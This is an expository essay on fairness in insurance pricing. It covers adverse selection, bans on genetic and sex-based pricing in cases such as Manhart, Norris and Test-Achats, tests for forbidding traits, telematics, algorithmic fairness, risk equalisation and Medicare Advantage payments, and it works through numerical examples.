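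A law against pricing by the test protects those people too, but it can fail in a different way, by leading low-risk people to drop their cover. Suppose customers learn their results privately and insurers must charge everyone the same price. For a low-risk person, going without cover is worth 12,000^0.9 × 2,000^0.1, or about 10,030, slightly more than the 10,000 left after paying a 2,000 premium. Low-risk people therefore leave, and the price for high-risk people rises to 3,000. Before the test, this outcome is worth about 9,500 to each person, compared with 9,950 under risk-based prices. Adverse selection here does about ten times as much harm as reclassification risk. If customers were a little more cautious, however, they would all stay insured, and the law would give everyone the full 10,000.

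So we can't tell from theory which harm is larger. The economists Ben Handel, Igal Hendel and Michael Whinston estimated both in a 2015 study, using medical claims and plan choices from a large American employer to simulate a health insurance market. When insurers could not price by health, healthier people moved to a less generous plan until the more generous one had no buyers left. The welfare loss from this was substantial, but the loss from reclassification risk when insurers could use some health information was about five times larger. This is good evidence for a common price where the worst effect of adverse selection is less generous cover. It is weaker evidence for one in markets where people respond by buying no insurance, as they did in the worked example.

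A low-risk adult can still object that they never signed the imaginary contract. Daniels discussed Rawls's answer to this sort of complaint, which is that an agreement between people who know their advantages preserves those advantages, so a fair agreement is one they would make without that knowledge. Daniels acknowledged that this answer needs its own defence, which has to explain why an agreement made in ignorance should bind people who are no longer ignorant.

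Pantin prefers to fund the safety net through taxes, despite his concession about insurance before birth. A law on prices may need to make insurance compulsory to stop low-risk people leaving, and he thinks compulsion destroys the voluntary character that makes markets valuable. He also thinks the transfer has less democratic legitimacy when it is made through premiums because a tax would be politically difficult.

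American experience with separate public schemes gives some reason to doubt this preference. Stone's essay in The American Prospect describes how some fifteen states had set up pools for people whom insurers rejected. Members paid up to twice the usual rate and faced very high deductibles, and the pools still ran at a loss. People with cheap private cover had little reason to campaign for anything better, so although a separate transfer may be more honest, as Pantin says, it is also easier to neglect.

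### Letting the transfer set its own size

Another reply to Pantin is that a tax may be the clumsier way to redistribute. Most economically minded legal scholars think that legal rules should aim at efficiency and that redistribution should be left entirely to taxes. Logue and Avraham (2003), in *Redistributing Optimally*, mostly agree about income, which tax authorities are good at measuring. For other kinds of inequality, they ask which institution can better observe the disadvantage and which can better transfer the money.

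Their clearest case is Huntington's disease, a neurological illness caused by a defect in a single gene. Symptoms usually begin between 35 and 45, followed by about fifteen years of high medical costs. Carriers can do nothing to change their chances, so the case for helping them doesn't depend on any view about responsibility for lifestyle choices. To help them through taxes, a government would have to find out who has the gene, estimate in advance how much it adds to their lifetime health costs, and pay them that amount. If the government instead forbids insurers to use genetic information, none of these steps is needed, because the insurance pool pays carriers' bills as they arrive.

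Suppose ten members of a pool of 100,000 have the disease and each costs 40,000 a year more than average. Everyone's premium rises by 4. If a new treatment raises the extra cost to 60,000, the increase becomes 6 instead, without any official having to identify a carrier or revise a benefit. Logue and Avraham call this the market's "invisible redistributive hand", and expect competition between insurers to produce something close to the right transfer.

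The transfer pays only for what the policy covers, so it does not make up for the suffering or the lost years of life. It can also cause adverse selection if carriers know their status and insurers don't. Logue and Avraham expect this to be a small problem when the gene is rare and the pool is large, and smaller still in group insurance, since people choose a job for many reasons besides its health plan. They add that a ban would have to apply to both individual and group insurers, because otherwise sellers of individual policies could use cheap genetic tests to draw the healthiest members out of the groups.

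The legal scholar Richard Epstein objected that a pool is a narrow and arbitrary tax base. If carriers tend to work in certain industries or live in certain regions, their colleagues and neighbours will pay for them while everyone else pays nothing. If the same ten patients were in a pool of 1,000, each member would owe 400 instead of 4. A cleaner would also pay the same flat addition to the premium as a surgeon. Logue and Avraham concede that spreading the cost over all taxpayers would be better in principle, but doubt that the gain would justify the administrative cost where the extra premium is small. For larger burdens, they suggest statewide or national reinsurance, in which insurers pool their most expensive cases. People without insurance would still neither pay nor benefit, so Logue and Avraham also consider subsidies and compulsory cover.

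Each of these repairs makes the arrangement more like a tax. Logue and Avraham accept this because they think the distinction between premiums and taxes was never very firm, and they sketch a system that combines the two. Insurers would put carriers in a separate pool, the difference in claims would be the cost of the gene, and the government would use that figure to set a payment from general taxation. This system keeps most of the advantage in measurement and answers Epstein's complaint, but it requires someone to identify the carriers.

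Most expensive illnesses, including heart disease and many cancers, depend on both genes and behaviour. Logue and Avraham suggest that, for such illnesses, a regulator could let insurers charge carriers of a risk-raising gene only part of the extra expected cost, say 20 percent. If the gene adds 1,000 a year to expected costs, the carrier would pay 200 more and the rest of the pool would cover the other 800. They compare this to how governments redistribute income, which also comes partly from choice and partly from luck, without trying to equalise it.

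### Solidarity outside the premium

Sharing the cost of flood risk is harder to justify than sharing the cost of genetic risk, because cheap insurance can encourage people to leave their houses unprotected. *That's Not Fair! Navigating the Duality of Fairness in Insurance* (Chalkias, Jarzabkowski and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-year study of a national disaster insurance scheme in an unnamed country, under the pseudonym Fair Inc. The study draws on 238 documents and 69 interviews, 38 of them with people at Fair Inc. The government and the insurance industry had created the scheme together after better risk models and worse weather made home insurance too expensive for many owners. One interviewee at Fair Inc. had seen risk-based premiums of $35,000 to $50,000 for a home worth $350,000.

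Insurers in this market still model each home's risk and sell the policies. They can pass any home's disaster risk to Fair Inc. at a fixed price that depends on the home's value but not on its exposure. If Fair Inc. charges 500, an insurer that expects flood losses of 3,000 a year on a home will pass on the risk and can then offer the owner an affordable policy. If it expects losses of 200, it will keep the risk. Fair Inc. pays the claims for the risks it takes on, and a small levy on all policyholders funds the subsidy.

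Insurers here use accurate prediction to identify whom to subsidise. This is almost the reverse of the method for Huntington's disease, which was attractive because nobody needed to identify the carriers. The levy also gives the scheme a much wider base than any one insurer's customers, though a narrower one than general taxation, since only people with insurance pay it. An interviewee at Fair Inc. said that eight out of ten people were saving 50 percent or more. The study is qualitative and has no comparison group, so it is better evidence of how the scheme works than of its effects.

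The fixed price doesn't reward owners for reducing their risk. Installing flood barriers makes a home safer but doesn't move it into a cheaper price band. Insurers usually make the problem worse by repairing a damaged house exactly as it was, which leaves it just as vulnerable to the next flood. Fair Inc. responded by paying for more resilient repairs after a claim, and by pressing the government to invest in defences and restrict building in dangerous places. According to an internal report, existing national measures had cut disaster losses by about 80 percent. But Fair Inc. could not compel insurers or the government to act.

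The law that created the scheme requires it to close eventually and return the market to risk-based prices. The scheme's managers began to describe their goal as "affordable risk-reflective pricing", which will be possible for a house only if someone makes it safer before the scheme closes. A government official told the researchers that insurance will become unaffordable again for houses that cannot be made safer.

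## The case for barring certain traits, however well they predict

Someone can accept higher insurance premiums for houses on a flood plain and still object when a pension fund charges a woman more because she is a woman, even if both prices match expected losses. People who take this view accept risk-based pricing in general but want to stop insurers from using particular characteristics, which lawyers call protected traits. Any such ban creates a cross-subsidy, but only as a side effect.

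Judges worked out much of this position in three cases about sex. None of the outcomes depended on the insurers' statistics being wrong.

### Manhart, Norris and Test-Achats

The Los Angeles Department of Water and Power's pension fund paid the same monthly pension to men and women who retired at the same age with the same salary and length of service. Because women live longer on average, the department required women to contribute 14.84 percent more. Female employees sued under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids employers to discriminate against any individual because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the extra charge was unlawful.

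The department had argued that equal contributions would make men subsidise women. Suppose that everyone earned the same and that men paid 100 a month and women 114.84. With 10,000 men and 2,000 women, the fund could raise the same total by charging everyone about 102.47, so each man would pay 2.47 more and each woman 12.37 less. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for the court, replied that such subsidies are common in group insurance, where healthy workers pay for the sick and unmarried workers pay towards the pensions of married ones. In his view, "nothing more than habit makes one 'subsidy' seem less fair than the other."

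Accuracy was no defence because the statute protects individuals. Many women die younger than the average man, and a woman who did so would have taken home less pay throughout her career without receiving any benefit in return. Stevens added that actuaries could surely find differences in life expectancy between races, and that nobody could reasonably think Congress had meant to allow race-based deductions from pay. The department claimed that it had charged for longevity rather than sex, but sex was the only factor it had considered. Stevens also suspected that much of the gap in lifespan came from men smoking more.

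The ruling left open whether an employer could take equal contributions from men and women and pay them unequal pensions. Arizona let its employees put part of their wages into lifetime monthly annuities sold by companies the state had selected. Education Week (1983) reported that Nathalie Norris, a state employee, would receive $320 a month where a man would get $354 for the same investment. The companies' tables distinguished people of the same age only by sex, not by smoking, weight or medical history.

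Arizona replied that the two annuities were worth the same. Leaving interest aside, a man's $354 a month for 200 months and a woman's $320 a month for about 221 months both come to $70,800. In *Arizona Governing Committee v. Norris* (1983), five U.S. Supreme Court justices rejected this argument because the annuities are equally valuable only if one predicts each person's lifespan from their sex, which *Manhart* had ruled out. Whether Norris got equal value depends on whose average counts as hers, which is the reference-class problem, and the justices held that an employer may not choose the average of women. With equal numbers of men and women, a common rate would have paid everyone about $336 a month.

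Both rulings bound only employers. Justice Thurgood Marshall wrote in *Norris* that insurance companies could still sell sex-based annuities to the public, and a different majority allowed pensions from past contributions to stay unequal. Sex-based pricing has remained largely legal in individual insurance in the United States. When Avraham, Logue and the legal scholar Daniel Schwarcz surveyed state insurance laws in 2014, they were surprised by how rarely states barred insurers from using even the most suspect traits.

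A 2004 EU directive required insurers to offer men and women equal premiums and benefits, but let member states allow differences where sex was a determining factor in the risk and accurate statistics supported its use. Belgium used this exemption for life insurance. The consumer organisation Test-Achats and two individuals challenged the Belgian law, and the country's constitutional court referred the question to the EU's highest court.

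In such a case, an official called an Advocate General advises the judges before they rule. In *Association Belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others*, Kokott (2010) recommended striking down the exemption. She asked the judges to imagine a health insurer that set premiums by skin colour because skin cancer risk varies with it. That would plainly be unacceptable, whether the customer paid more or less. She argued that sex was no different, since it too is inseparable from a person and beyond their influence. Lifespan also depends on work, diet, drugs, exercise and social conditions. Insurers used sex because it was easier to record than these, and she did not think convenience could justify it.

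The European Court of Justice's *Association Belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others v Conseil des ministres* (2011) reached the same result on narrower grounds. The directive's purpose was to apply equal premiums and benefits, which presupposed that men and women were in comparable situations. An exemption with no end date worked against that purpose, so the court declared it invalid from 21 December 2012. The quality of the statistics did not matter, because once the law treats two groups as comparable, a difference in their average claims no longer justifies different prices. This reasoning gives little guidance on which other traits insurers should give up. Writers looking for a broader principle often quote Kokott's remark about influence as if the court had made it.

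### Which true generalisations to forbid

An insurer can't treat people as individuals by ignoring all group averages, because it has nothing else to price with. If Arizona's companies had paid smokers more than non-smokers, non-smokers who died young would have received less than their annuity's price assumed, and Stevens's complaint about women who die young would apply to them too. *Manhart* therefore depends on the list of traits that Congress wrote, and anyone drafting such a list needs a reason to include sex and leave out smoking.

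The philosopher Benjamin Eidelson, in *Discrimination and Disrespect* (2015), interprets "treating people as individuals" in a way that allows generalisation. On his account, it requires giving reasonable weight to evidence of how people have shaped their own lives, and not disparaging their capacity to make their own choices. If he is right, predicting reckless driving from sex looks worse than predicting lifespan from sex, because people have much more control over how they drive than over when they die. The objection to using sex would then be rather weak for pension tables, although the American cases were about them.

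Barry and Charpentier sort historical disputes over insurance classes by what the critics alleged. In some disputes, the class didn't match the risk because of error or prejudice. American training manuals for underwriters in the 1970s, for example, described women as unreliable and incapable of financial decisions. Someone who only wants accurate prices can reject such stereotypes without a special ban. In other disputes, the class did predict losses, but critics said it didn't cause them. In the hardest disputes, people accepted that the trait caused losses but still thought it wrong to charge for it, because the charge would entrench an existing injustice, create a new one, or penalise people for something involuntary.

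Four tests are meant to identify which accurate generalisations insurers should be barred from using. The tests are whether people control the trait, whether it causes the loss, whether using it demeans them, and whether using it adds to an earlier injustice.

### Traits that people don't control

The control test comes from luck egalitarianism. It allows an insurer to charge more for speeding but not for carrying the gene for Huntington's disease. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin called the results of deliberate gambles option luck and the results of unchosen risks brute luck.

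Dworkin also saw that insurance can turn brute luck into option luck. Suppose two people have the same chance of going blind and can buy cover at the same price. If one declines it and then goes blind, they have lost a gamble they chose to take. But this reasoning holds only if both people had the same offer. If an insurer charges one of them triple because of a hereditary eye disease, the offers are no longer equal, and that person's decision to go without cover is no longer a free gamble in the same sense.

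Nobody chooses their age, yet few people mind when a life insurer charges a 60-year-old more than a 30-year-old. Kokott distinguished age from sex on the grounds that age changes naturally. Someone who lives long enough will pay both the young person's price and the old person's, so age-based prices needn't leave anyone worse off than others over a whole life. Under sex-based pricing, a man is charged the male price all his life. This is a good reason to treat the two traits differently, but it concerns whether a disadvantage is permanent, not whether people can control the trait.

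People also disagree about what counts as a choice. Barry and Charpentier note that some see living in a disaster-prone area as voluntary, while others reply that poorer households can't afford to live anywhere safer. Smoking may not be entirely voluntary either. The statistician Ronald Fisher argued in the 1950s that a genetic disposition might lead people both to smoke and to develop lung cancer. He was wrong to doubt that smoking causes cancer, but genes could still make some people more likely to smoke.

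Pantin objects that a ban on all unchosen traits wouldn't reliably help the unlucky. In his example, poor families live in modest houses beside fire-prone wilderness because they have had few opportunities, and rich families have inherited mansions in a protected area. Neither group chose its situation. A ban would stop insurers from charging the poor families more for their exposure to fire, but also from charging them less for their cheaper houses.

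This can go wrong, as an invented example shows. Suppose there are equal numbers of modest houses, each worth 100,000 with a 1 percent yearly chance of burning down, and mansions, each worth 1,000,000 with a 0.2 percent chance. The expected yearly losses are 1,000 per house and 2,000 per mansion. If insurers may use neither exposure nor value, every household pays 1,500, so the poor families pay 500 a year more under a rule meant to protect them. If the mansions' risk were only 0.05 percent, their expected loss would be 500, everyone would pay 750, and the same rule would save the poor families 250 a year.

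One reply is that a legislature could forbid pricing by exposure and still allow pricing by value. With the original figures, insurers would then charge everyone about 0.27 percent of the home's value, or 273 for a modest house and 2,727 for a mansion. Pantin answers with the usual economic case for redistributing through taxes, although he accepts Logue and Avraham's argument that bans can do better than taxes in some cases, such as severe genetic disease.

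Targeting works, but the legislature then has to ask who holds each trait and who would gain if insurers ignored it, not just whether people chose it. Insurers could still price on an equally unchosen trait whenever doing so favours the disadvantaged. That is closer to risk solidarity for selected groups than to a rule against pricing on traits people can't control. It also can't explain the rulings on sex, which forbid charging either sex more.

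### Traits that don't cause the loss

Kokott's complaint that insurers used sex as a substitute for other things suggests a different test, which is whether a trait causes claims or only stands in for something that does. In American class actions of the 1980s, plaintiffs argued that women cost car insurers less because they drove less, so sex was only a rough guide to the mileage that caused accidents. Suppose claims cost 4 per 100 kilometres whoever is driving, and that men average 15,000 kilometres a year and women 10,000. Prices based on sex would be 600 for men and 400 for women. A woman who drove 15,000 kilometres would pay 200 too little, and a man who drove 10,000 would pay 200 too much. Charging by the kilometre would correct both errors.

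In this example the causal variable also predicts better, so critics and actuaries ought to agree about it. Insurers may still prefer a cruder variable because it costs less to collect. The legal scholar Robert Works warned in 1977 that underwriters used cheap indicators in place of solid information about customers, and that this invited amateur psychology and prejudice.

The test is much harder to apply when the causes are uncertain. American insurers found that credit scores predicted claims, and regulators held hearings to find out why. As Barry and Charpentier recount from the sociologist Barbara Kiviat's research, insurers said that people with good scores were more careful. Public representatives replied that the scores predicted whether someone would file a claim after an accident, but not whether they would have an accident. They thought the real cause was a customer's economic position,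 which is still a causal explanation of why some customers cost more. Policymakers objected to pricing on that basis because they did not think people deserved to pay more for earning less. That is a moral judgement, and more evidence about causes could not have supplied it.

People can also be confident in a false causal explanation. In 1896 Frederick Hoffman, supported by the Prudential life insurance company, published a book attributing the higher mortality of Black Americans to innate racial differences. Others would have looked for the causes in the conditions Black Americans had to live in. Barry and Charpentier conclude that whether people accept a correlation as causal depends partly on what makes sense to them at the time.

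Even a proven cause is not always an acceptable basis for a price. Skin colour affects the risk of skin cancer, but Kokott expected everyone to reject premiums based on it. The European directive also forbade insurers to charge women more for the costs of pregnancy and maternity, which, for biological reasons, only women can incur. The causal test helps exclude predictors that are merely convenient proxies, but it would have allowed both of these pricing practices.

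### Prices that demean

The legal philosopher Deborah Hellman proposed in *When Is Discrimination Wrong?* (2008) that a distinction is wrongful when it demeans people, which means treating them as having lower moral worth. If a school principal seats pupils on the left or right of a hall by the first letter of their surnames, nobody has a complaint. Seating Black pupils on one side and white pupils on the other is different, even if the seats are equally good. Whether an act demeans people depends on its meaning in its social setting and the power of the person doing it. The principal's intentions and the pupils' feelings don't settle the question.

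Race-based life insurance fits this account well. In the late nineteenth century, American insurers charged everyone the same premium but paid smaller claims on the lives of Black customers. Massachusetts banned racial distinctions in premiums in 1884, and other states followed. Hoffman argued in his book that equal rates would be unfair to white customers given the difference in mortality, and that insurers could therefore obey such laws only by refusing to insure Black people. The difference in mortality was real, but the country treated Black people as inferior in almost every other respect. Insurers expressed the same view by using a separate table for them, and would have done so however carefully the actuaries had compiled it.

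Hellman's test, whether a classification demeans people, explains why pricing by race seems worse than pricing by postcode or occupation, even when all three predict equally well. Pantin accepts that this objection may be decisive where a risk class correlates with race or reinforces a stereotype, but he points out that charging more for flood cover in high-risk places demeans hardly anyone.

The demeaning test is harder to apply to sex. Using a table that shows women living longer doesn't obviously express contempt for them. Young men in Europe used to pay much more than young women for car insurance, which may have implied that they drove badly, but they had no history of being treated as lesser citizens. The test seems to allow both practices, yet *Test-Achats* forbids them. A supporter of the ruling could say that a symmetrical rule is simpler and that any official sorting by sex perpetuates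 old assumptions, a worry Stevens also raised. But the second argument relies on the ban's likely effects on attitudes, which are difficult to measure.

Hellman had written earlier about a case that shows the limits of the test from the other side. In the 1990s it emerged that some American insurers were refusing cover to women whose partners had beaten them, or charging them more. Such women do have higher expected medical costs and a higher risk of early death. In *Is Actuarially Fair Insurance Pricing Actually Fair?* (1997), Hellman used their situation to challenge the idea that an accurate price is therefore a fair one. An insurer could say, perhaps sincerely, that it thought no less of an abused woman than of a customer with diabetes and was only counting likely claims. Many people who believed the insurer would still find the practice appalling. (It also gives a woman a reason to hide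 the abuse from her doctor, since the insurer may read her medical records.)

### Prices that add to an earlier injustice

Hellman's later work explains this reaction by a duty not to compound injustice. The man who beat the woman wronged her. When an insurer charges her more because of the violence, it uses the effects of that wrong as a reason to make her worse off again. The insurer did not cause that harm and may have no general duty to repair it, but it can have a duty not to extend it into another part of her life.

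The same idea applies to redlining, in which banks and insurers refused to serve whole districts that were mostly Black. A survey commissioned by the US federal government in the 1960s found that many financial institutions did this, and the practice led services and infrastructure in some cities to deteriorate. A neighbourhood that can't get loans or insurance falls into disrepair, and houses in disrepair are more likely to burn or flood. An insurer that later charges residents an accurate price is charging them for damage that earlier refusals helped to cause.

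Unlike the demeaning test, the duty not to compound injustice doesn't depend on what a price expresses, but its breadth is a problem. If poverty, bad housing and polluted air are partly the products of injustice, so are many of the illnesses and accidents that follow from them, and a strict duty would rule out a large share of risk-based pricing. An insurer would also have to know which part of a customer's risk came from a wrong. If one person is hit by a drunk driver and another by a falling branch, and both have the same spinal injury and the same future medical bills, the duty seems to protect only the first from a higher premium. Anyone who thinks both should pay the ordinary price is relying on something else, most likely the argument from need.

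In *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction* (2021), Eidelson distinguished two objections to a decision. One is that it may wrong a particular person by building on an injustice they have suffered. The other is that it may harm society by keeping a group disadvantaged. In insurance, these objections call for different rules. A woman whose partner beat her has a claim against a higher premium even if abused women are spread evenly across every class and race. The objection about harm to society supports a ban only where the trait is concentrated in a disadvantaged group and the price is high enough to help keep that group disadvantaged, as when car insurance costs so much in a poor district that residents can't drive to better jobs.

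### Charging for what people do

Of the four tests, control most directly suggests what insurers should measure instead. If people should pay only for what they choose, it is natural to record their choices. Car insurers can do this with telematics devices, which record how a customer drives. The insurer scores the driving on signs such as hard braking and raises or lowers the premium accordingly. Health and life insurers can try something similar with fitness bracelets, for instance by offering a discount for regular exercise.

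The European rules on sex encouraged the use of telematics in car insurance. Barry and Charpentier quote the reinsurer Munich Re, which expected telematics to reward better drivers whatever their sex, and thought more of the better young drivers would be women. Women as a group might then keep part of their old discount, but each woman would have to drive well to get it, and a careful young man could get it too. In the United States, a bill called the Prohibit Auto Insurance Discrimination Act proposed barring car insurers from using any factor not directly related to driving.

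A surcharge for speeding is appealing because speeding causes accidents and the surcharge demeans nobody. It also meets Eidelson's demand for attention to how a person has actually behaved. Drivers can avoid the surcharge by slowing down, whereas they can do nothing about a price based on sex.

But people don't always choose how they behave. Imagine that two equally careful drivers each cover 10,000 kilometres a year. One works in an office and drives only by day, while the other cleans the office and does half of her driving late at night. If claims cost the insurer 4 per 100 kilometres by day and 8 at night, an accurate price is 400 for the office worker and 600 for the cleaner. If darkness and tiredness cause more crashes, the difference also passes the causal test. The cleaner could avoid the higher price only by finding another job, and jobs that require night driving are often badly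 paid. A fitness bracelet raises the same problem, because a daily run is harder to fit in for someone who works two jobs and may be impossible for someone with a damaged hip.

Behavioural prices may also be harder to contest than prices based on sex. Barry and Charpentier describe research on a telematics product whose sellers presented risk as a personal choice and no longer as an uncertainty that customers pool. A cleaner who pays 600 under such a scheme seems responsible for her own price. They also warn that if insurers manage to price each person separately, those with the worst scores may be unable to afford any cover.

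An insurer could respond by charging for speeding, which drivers can easily change, and ignoring the time of day they drive, which many can't. If one driver in ten is a night cleaner like the one above and the other nine drive by day, everyone would pay 420. Each day driver would pay 20 more, and the cleaner would pay 180 less. But a competitor could still offer the day drivers a price of 400, so the arrangement would probably need a law against pricing by time of day. Lawmakers would then have to decide, as they did with sex, whether to bar a trait that predicts losses well.

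## The case for predicting accurately and correcting the price afterwards

A legislature that objects to insurance prices based on sex or working hours can forbid insurers to use those facts in their models. Some economists and computer scientists think it is better to keep those facts in the models and adjust the resulting prices.

The argument starts with *Algorithmic Fairness* by Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018), which criticised efforts to blind algorithms to race. Its main claim is that "a preference for fairness should not change the choice of estimator", the procedure that turns data into predictions. People who want fairer outcomes should instead change how they use the predictions, for instance by setting different thresholds for different groups. In the paper's example of college admissions, including variables such as race could increase both equity and efficiency.

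*An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms* (Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2020) proved a more general result. Suppose a planner has a limited number of places to fill. A model predicts an outcome θ for each applicant, and the planner gives each group a weight ψ that reflects how much its members' outcomes matter. The best policy is to admit the applicants with the highest ψ × θ. If one applicant has a predicted outcome of 60 and another, from a disadvantaged group, has 50, equal weights favour the first. A weight of 1.5 on the disadvantaged group raises the second applicant's score to 75 and reverses the choice. The planner's concern for equality affects only ψ. An error in θ can send the place to the wrong person whatever the weights are, so the planner always wants the best available prediction.

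The theorem is about who gets a place, not what they pay, but similar reasoning applies to insurance. An insurer that predicts risk accurately doesn't have to charge a matching price, and it can use the prediction to give a discount to high-risk customers, whom it couldn't otherwise identify. Fair Inc., the disaster scheme, relied on insurers' predictions to find the homes that needed a subsidy.

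This reasoning assumes that whoever makes the prediction also wants the fair outcome, or that someone else can impose it. Rambachan and colleagues studied private firms, some of them prejudiced, and concluded that a regulator who can inspect a firm's data, training procedure and decision rule should let the firm use any characteristic that predicts the outcome. But in their model, groups with the same observed characteristics have the same average outcome, and the regulator wants only to stop prejudice. Neither condition fits risk solidarity, which deliberately moves money between people whose expected losses differ. In insurance, the argument therefore needs a body with the authority to set and enforce a transfer.

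People must also agree on what to predict. Rambachan and colleagues mention a health care tool that produced large racial disparities because its developers trained it to predict the cost of caring for patients rather than their health. Cost is the natural target for a premium, but it understates the needs of people who have received too little care.

### How payments between insurers work

Health insurance already applies this idea through risk equalisation. Suppose insurers A and B have the same number of members, with average expected costs of 5,000 at A and 3,000 at B, and the law makes both charge 4,000. A then loses 1,000 per member and B gains 1,000. A fund can correct this by collecting 1,000 per member from B and passing it to A. Both insurers then break even, and every customer still pays 4,000.

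In practice, a fund calculates the payments person by person. Write F for the fund's prediction of a member's cost, C for the cost that the insurer itself expects, and m for the average cost across the market, which is also the common premium. The fund pays the insurer F − m for each member, and a negative figure means that the insurer pays the fund. The insurer's expected profit on a member is

m + (F − m) − C = F − C.

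The common premium cancels out, so the insurer gains or loses only where its own prediction differs from the fund's. If the fund knows only age, it might predict 4,000 for each of two 60-year-olds. An insurer that knows one of them has diabetes might expect costs of 6,000 for that person and 2,000 for the other. It would lose 2,000 on the member with diabetes and make 2,000 on the healthy one. Adding diabetes to the fund's formula removes both the loss and the profit. Better prediction therefore protects the pool here by making sick people no less profitable than healthy ones, although it breaks up the pool in an unregulated market.

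A fund shouldn't simply match each person's actual bills, because insurers would then have no reason to control what they spend. *Identifying Undercompensated Groups Defined By Multiple Attributes in Risk Adjustment* (2021) describes the formula for American Medicare's private plans, which instead uses diagnoses from the previous year to predict spending in the current one. An illness first diagnosed in March therefore doesn't raise the plan's payment until the following year. The formula came into use in 2004, and its designers fitted it to data on people in the traditional public programme.

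### Patients whom the formula underpays

Insurers in these markets usually can't reject an applicant, but they can make a plan unattractive to people they would rather not cover. *Limitations of P-Values and R^2 for Stepwise Regression Building* (2018) gives the example of people with mental health or substance use disorders. A plan can put them off by including few providers who treat those conditions. *Fair Regression for Health Care Spending* (Zink and Rose, 2019) traces this incentive to formulas that predict too little spending for particular groups.

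Suppose that among 100 members, 80 are healthy and cost 2,000 each, ten have chronic pain and cost 4,000 each, and ten have both chronic pain and an addiction and cost 10,000 each. If the formula may use chronic pain but not addiction, perhaps because regulators fear that insurers would exaggerate it, the best prediction for everyone with chronic pain is their average cost of 7,000. An insurer then loses 3,000 on each member with an addiction. Researchers often measure this shortfall with a predictive ratio, a group's predicted cost divided by its actual cost, which is 0.7 for these members.

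Zink and Rose propose fitting the formula to the data differently. Ordinary regression minimises the error across everyone, and they add constraints or penalties that bring the predictions for chosen groups closer to those groups' actual costs. In the example, a strict constraint would raise the prediction for chronic pain to 10,000. Insurers would stop losing money on members with an addiction, but the fund would overpay by 6,000 for each member with chronic pain alone, and the total squared error would double.

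Because an equalisation formula sets payments as well as making predictions, altering it amounts to altering a price, even if doing so seems to break the rule against adjusting the estimator for fairness. A fund could instead keep its most accurate prediction and pay a separate, visible supplement for the groups that insurers avoid. That would be closer to what Kleinberg and colleagues recommend, although the fund would have to know who belongs to those groups.

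There is good evidence that insurers respond to such gaps. Geruso, Layton and Prinz (2019), in *Screening in Contract Design*, studied the formularies of plans on the Affordable Care Act's insurance exchanges. A formulary lists the drugs a plan covers and how much patients pay for them. Risk equalisation and reinsurance had removed the incentive to avoid most kinds of customer, but a minority, whom insurers could identify by the drugs they needed, were still predictably unprofitable. Plans covered those drugs in ways consistent with an attempt to deter these customers.

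Insurers may also charge patients more for a drug because it is expensive, so a high charge alone doesn't show that an insurer wants to keep them away. In a model in an appendix by Geruso and colleagues, the distortion depends on how closely use of a service is related to a customer's profitability. Deterrence should therefore be strongest for drugs whose users lose the insurer money after equalisation, which needn't be the most expensive drugs.

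*Screening in Exchanges* (Geruso, 2017) gives an example involving multiple sclerosis. In 2015, the National Multiple Sclerosis Society complained to the federal health department about plans that put every covered treatment for the disease in the specialty tier. The department had called a similar practice, placing most or all drugs for a condition on the highest-cost tiers, a sign of discrimination. Someone with the disease who compares plans will see the high charges and look for another plan, so the insurer never has to reject an application.

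### Payments that depend on insurers' own records

Using diagnoses improves the formula's predictions, but insurers help supply those diagnoses. If a plan records an extra diagnosis and the predicted cost rises from 10,000 to 12,000, the plan gets 2,000 more even if the member needs no extra care. The extra money comes from competitors in a fund that only moves money between insurers, but from the public programme in Medicare Advantage, a system of private plans.

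MedPAC's *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), a report by the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, estimates that Medicare will spend 14 percent more on members of Medicare Advantage plans in 2026 than it would spend on the same people in traditional Medicare. The difference is a projected $76 billion, or 12 percent of all payments to the plans. Healthcare Dive reports that payments would be 99 percent of what traditional Medicare would spend if not for two distortions. Favourable selection adds 11 percentage points, and more intensive coding of diagnoses adds 4.

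MedPAC defines favourable selection as the tendency of people who cost less than their risk score predicts to join private plans. Suppose the formula predicts 10,000 for everyone with a certain score, but the people who choose private plans would have cost only 9,000 anyway. The plans then receive 1,000 per member for savings they didn't make. This can happen even if plans make no effort to deter the sick, so the 11 points don't measure misconduct.

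The industry disputes the figures. In *MedPAC*, a memo for an industry group, Buck (2026) cites an analysis in which officials at the federal agency that runs Medicare put the effect of coding at only 1.5 to 2 percent. If that estimate and MedPAC's other figures are right, the total overpayment is still around 12 percent. A revised formula has also reduced coding intensity since 2024, according to HMP Global Learning Network's *Medicare Advantage Overpayments Persist Despite New Efforts to Curb Costs*. So the coding problem is at least partly fixable, but selection accounts for most of the estimated overpayment.

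### Limiting the gap between prices

An alternative to equalisation with a common price is to let prices differ within a limit. *α-Fair Insurance Pricing* (Zhang, Liu and Shi, 2026) groups customers into classes that are alike in every variable insurers may use freely, but whose members differ in a sensitive trait such as sex. The lowest premium in a class must be at least a fraction α of the highest. With α at 0, insurers may charge each group its full expected loss, and with α at 1 everyone in the class pays the same. Premiums in each class must also cover that class's expected losses, so no class depends on a subsidy from another. The method minimises average squared error subject to both conditions.

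Suppose half of a class has an expected loss of 600 and half has 400, and α is 0.8. Charging 600 and 400 would break the rule, because 400 is only two thirds of 600. If h is the higher premium, the lower one is 0.8h, and the method minimises

½(h − 600)² + ½(0.8h − 400)².

The minimum is at h = 920/1.64, or about 561, which makes the lower premium about 449. High-risk customers pay 39 less than their expected loss and low-risk customers pay 49 more. The average premium is about 505, while the average expected loss is 500.

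The extra 5 per person comes from the choice of objective. Premiums of about 556 and 444 would also satisfy the rule and exactly cover the losses, but their squared error is about 1 percent larger. The method overcharges slightly because it minimizes squared error. A regulator might reasonably prefer the balanced prices.

The surplus can be much larger. Zhang and colleagues give a case with expected losses of 10 and 100 and α at 0.5, where nine customers in ten are low-risk. Under full pooling, everyone would pay 19. Their method charges high-risk customers about 44.62 and low-risk customers about 22.31, so even the low-risk customers pay more than 19. The insurer collects 24.54 per customer against an expected loss of 19. Requiring premiums to match total expected losses would lower the prices to about 34.55 and 17.27, and low-risk customers would then pay less than under full pooling.

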